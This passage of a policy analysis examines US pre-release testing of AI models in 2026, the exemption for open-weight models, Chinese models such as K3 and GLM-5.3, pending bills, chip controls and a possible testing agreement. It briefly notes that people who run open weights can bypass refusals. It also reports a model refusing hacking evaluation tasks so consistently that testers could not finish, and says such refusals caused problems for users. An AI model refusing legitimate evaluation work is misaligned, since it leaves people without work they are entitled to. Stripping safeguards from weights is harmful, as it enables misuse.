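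This explains why officials did not expect Moonshot to submit K3, but not why they excluded American open models, whose developers could take part as easily as OpenAI. Other motives probably contributed to that exclusion. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, thinks the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration wants more American open models. A 30-day review would delay those models while Chinese competitors released theirs without one.

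The exemption probably made little practical difference in August. K3 was well below the leading closed models at hacking, so a programme limited to state-of-the-art models might have excluded it anyway. The exemption would matter more if an open model caught up, because the government would then have no agreed way to review it before release. The White House went further than Reflection AI, an American open-model company, had requested, since the company had asked only for an exemption based on capability.

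The framework may also have created a bad incentive, because a developer with a dangerous model can avoid the review by publishing the weights, the one form of release that nobody can reverse. Few companies would give away their best model just to save 30 days, but one already planning to publish, as Meta was with Muse Spark Open, would have no reason under the framework to let the government test the model first.

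### Objections

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, warned that the exemption could give Chinese open-model companies a boost the administration probably did not want. The Straits Times calls the exemption a setback for Amodei, who had asked for mandatory tests of both open and closed models. After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* counters that the alarm may exceed the threat, because K3 did not gain full control in any of the 41 browser tasks. But K3 is a different, older model, so its result is weak evidence of how dangerous GLM-5.3 is.

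Other critics objected to the secrecy. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that the government might classify its tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works." Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the text. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan told Nolan (2026) that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". If officials later add open models to the program, open developers will have a particular need to know which results would prevent publication, because they cannot fix a problem after release.

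On 3 August, the day before the meeting, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, had complained about unpredictable rules. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asks for a public "statutory framework". It does not say that every developer should have to submit its models, though it is sometimes grouped with calls for mandatory testing. Nobody had yet reported the exemption, so the letter could not have been a response to it.

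The senators' main example was the June order against Fable and Mythos, which the government lifted only after negotiations closed to the public. They argued that customers who fear another sudden shutdown will turn to Chinese open models, which American officials cannot shut down. They asked for an explanation, within 30 days, of the criteria, the legal powers, the role of outside experts and how a company could appeal.

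Their argument supports a clear process more than strict or lenient rules, because a company can plan around a published 30-day test but not around an order that takes effect immediately. It also suggests that testing only closed models could push some customers towards open ones, particularly if the tests often delay launches.

### How safeguards differ between developers

SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2 show how much protection can vary without a common standard. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in both subjects. This is some of the only evidence that the lag is also short in biology, although answering biology questions is much easier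 than making a weapon.

The American government's assessment was slightly more favourable. CAISI (2026) called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed", but agreed that its safeguards let it help develop attacks. The two sets of tests probably used different requests, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

Refusals like those of Opus 4.7 cause problems, as Hugging Face found in July. GLM-5.2's developer avoided these problems by allowing nearly everything, which also does little to balance open access with safety.

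Better refusals would help most on Z.ai's own service, because CAISI notes that people who run the weights themselves can bypass refusals. SaferAI's results are good evidence that developers make different choices, but weaker evidence that a common rule on refusals would make open weights much safer. A rule on the knowledge or abilities left in the weights would improve safety more.

Developers outside a compromise can still adopt parts of it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. No American law or treaty required it to do either. But Z.ai chose the length of the delay, and Moonshot published K3 eleven days after launch.

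### Congress after the November elections

Two bills in Congress would change how the government deals with open models. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Republican congressman Gabe Evans, would promote American open models and require regular public warnings about models from foreign adversaries. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that Congress "advanced" the bill in September but did not make clear what stage it had reached.

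The newspaper calls this a double standard. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the criticism is partly right. A developer's nationality may matter to a business worried about espionage or censorship, but it matters much less to the victim of a cyberattack, who would be no better off if the attacker had used an American model. Warnings based on the same tests for every open model would be more useful and harder to dismiss.

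The FRONTIER Act, written by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would put a civilian federal body in charge of overseeing advanced AI. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a broader draft that the two had published in June. That draft would have given CAISI a legal basis and $100 million a year for three years, while keeping its standards voluntary. It also included grants for maintainers of widely used open-source software to write patches and run security audits. Glasswing showed how badly many of those maintainers need help, and the grants would protect people whether the next dangerous model was open or closed.

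By late November Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would override only weaker state laws, expand reporting of safety incidents, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The roundup mentions no change in how the bill treats open weights, so open developers still have to worry about where a future regulator would set the thresholds.

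Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They take control in January 2027, when any bill that has not become law will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The results make federal AI rules more likely, but Democratic leaders had not agreed on what those rules should be or which committees should write them. Trump, who prefers voluntary cooperation, can still veto a bill.

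The new majority's position on open models is also uncertain. Many Democrats want stronger oversight of AI companies, which could mean mandatory testing. But the senators warned in their August letter that badly designed limits on American models help Chinese ones. A law that required testing only for capable models, made the criteria public and treated open and closed developers alike would address both concerns in the United States, though it would not reach Moonshot without other measures.

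### Three ways to reach a developer that does not take part

An American law can act on the companies that host or use a foreign model, on the chips its developer needs, or through an agreement with the developer's government. Each affects a different set of risks:

| Measure | Risks it can reduce | Risks it cannot reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for hosts and business users | Leaked data, insecure software, and misuse by people who rely on a hosted service | Attacks by groups that run the weights themselves or use a host elsewhere |
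| Chip controls | The speed at which a foreign developer builds more dangerous models | Misuse of models already published |
| International agreement on testing | Release of a model that the parties agree is too dangerous | Secret models, cheating, and releases from countries outside the agreement |

#### Hosts and business users

Rules for hosting companies could work fairly well for K3 because the model is so large. A small criminal group is unlikely to own the 64 processors that Moonshot recommends, so it would probably pay a hosting company to run K3. That company can filter and monitor the group's requests, even though Moonshot cannot.

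How much this achieves depends on where blocked users go next. Suppose 80 per cent of people who want to misuse K3 need a host, and half of those use an American one. The host blocks 70 per cent of them, but half of the people it blocks find another service. The rule then prevents 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 14 per cent, of the misuse. If most other countries adopt the same rule, it might cover 90 per cent of hosted misuse and leave only a tenth of blocked users able to find another service. It would then prevent 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 45 per cent. Even a perfect rule for hosts would miss the 20 per cent with their own hardware, who may well be the most dangerous.

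The rule would have much less effect on small models such as Muse Glimmer, which people can run without a host. Other developers can also distill K3 into a model small enough to run on ordinary computers.

A rule for business users mostly protects the businesses and their customers. For example, it could require a bank to test a Chinese model for insecure code or to keep customer data off the developer's servers. These precautions are sensible and, unlike a ban, let a business keep using the model.

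Such a rule would affect many businesses. Global Times, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that open models handled 54 per cent of the text processed through one American service, Vercel's AI Gateway, on 25 August, mostly because of Chinese models. Vercel's customers are software developers, who may try new models sooner than other businesses. Still, the figure suggests that any rule for users would need an exemption for low-risk work and enough notice for companies to change models.

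#### Chips

Chip controls act earlier, while a foreign developer is training its models, and also limit how many customers it can serve. Kratsios accused Moonshot of buying servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and of using more of them in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot also had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips.

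If Kratsios is right, the existing controls did not stop Moonshot from using restricted chips to build K3. The controls may still have had some effect, since Moonshot might have built a stronger model with free access to the same chips. In November the government tried to close some of the gaps. On the 16th the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that investigators had suspected of smuggling chips, and six others. Members of both parties also wanted to add tighter controls to the annual defence bill.

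But American policy has not been consistent. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 to Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped sending its H200 chips to China. Alibaba's share was almost four times the number of chips Moonshot reportedly uses through the company. Officials cannot approve such sales and also rely on a chip shortage to keep Chinese open models behind.

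Better methods can also make up for fewer chips. If controls halved Moonshot's computing power, the 2.5-fold efficiency gain it claims for K3 would still leave it with the equivalent of 1.25 times its previous computing power. American developers can adopt similar improvements, so controls might preserve their lead without preventing open models from reaching a given level of danger.

That makes chip controls useful mainly for delay. If they lengthen the lag by a few months, defenders can install more patches before an open model gains a new hacking ability. They do not affect models already in circulation or require developers to test or filter new ones. They slow harmless models along with dangerous ones, which is a loss for open-access advocates.

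#### An agreement on testing

Of these measures, only an agreement could lead a foreign developer to hold back a dangerous model before anyone downloads it. For biological weapons, holding the model back matters more than anything a host or business can do after it has been downloaded.

A modest first step would be for developers everywhere to wait 30 days between launching a capable model and publishing its weights. Moonshot opened K3's hosted service before publishing the weights, which allowed UK AISI and CAISI to complete a preliminary test in a week. CAISI finished its full assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after that model's release, so a 30-day wait would give outside testers time for a similar assessment. Open-access advocates would have to accept the delay, and Moonshot would not have to hand its weights to a foreign government.

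Testers in a hosted test cannot fine-tune the model for harm unless the developer helps, so they may underestimate what attackers will do with the weights. One solution is for a Chinese institute to run that part of the test on Chinese models and an American institute to run it on American models, using methods both countries have agreed on. Each side would then have to trust the other's results or check some of them. Checking becomes easy once a developer publishes the weights, but that would be too late to prevent the damage from a false result.

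The two governments would also have to agree on what happens after a bad result. Without a commitment to delay publication, Moonshot could publish the model anyway, and the test would only give defenders a warning, though that would still be useful. China could require its developers to wait, and it has reportedly considered export controls on open weights. The large download sites could also refuse to host models that skipped the test, but this would work poorly unless Chinese sites did the same.

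The United States is currently in a weak position to ask for such a rule because it has excluded its own open models from pre-release testing, classified its cyber tests and kept its framework private. Moonshot can reasonably ask why it should pass a test that Meta does not have to take and that nobody outside the programme can see. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would also have excluded China from American-led work on international AI standards.

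The Chinese Ministry of Commerce asked in July for more dialogue on AI, but in the same statement threatened to retaliate if the United States punished Chinese developers. Chip controls and sanctions may therefore make an agreement harder to reach. The cooperation on biological weapons that Amodei hopes for may still be possible, since both countries would suffer in a pandemic. An agreement that began with a short testing period and a few biological dangers would require fewer concessions from Beijing than one that covered distillation, chips and open models together.
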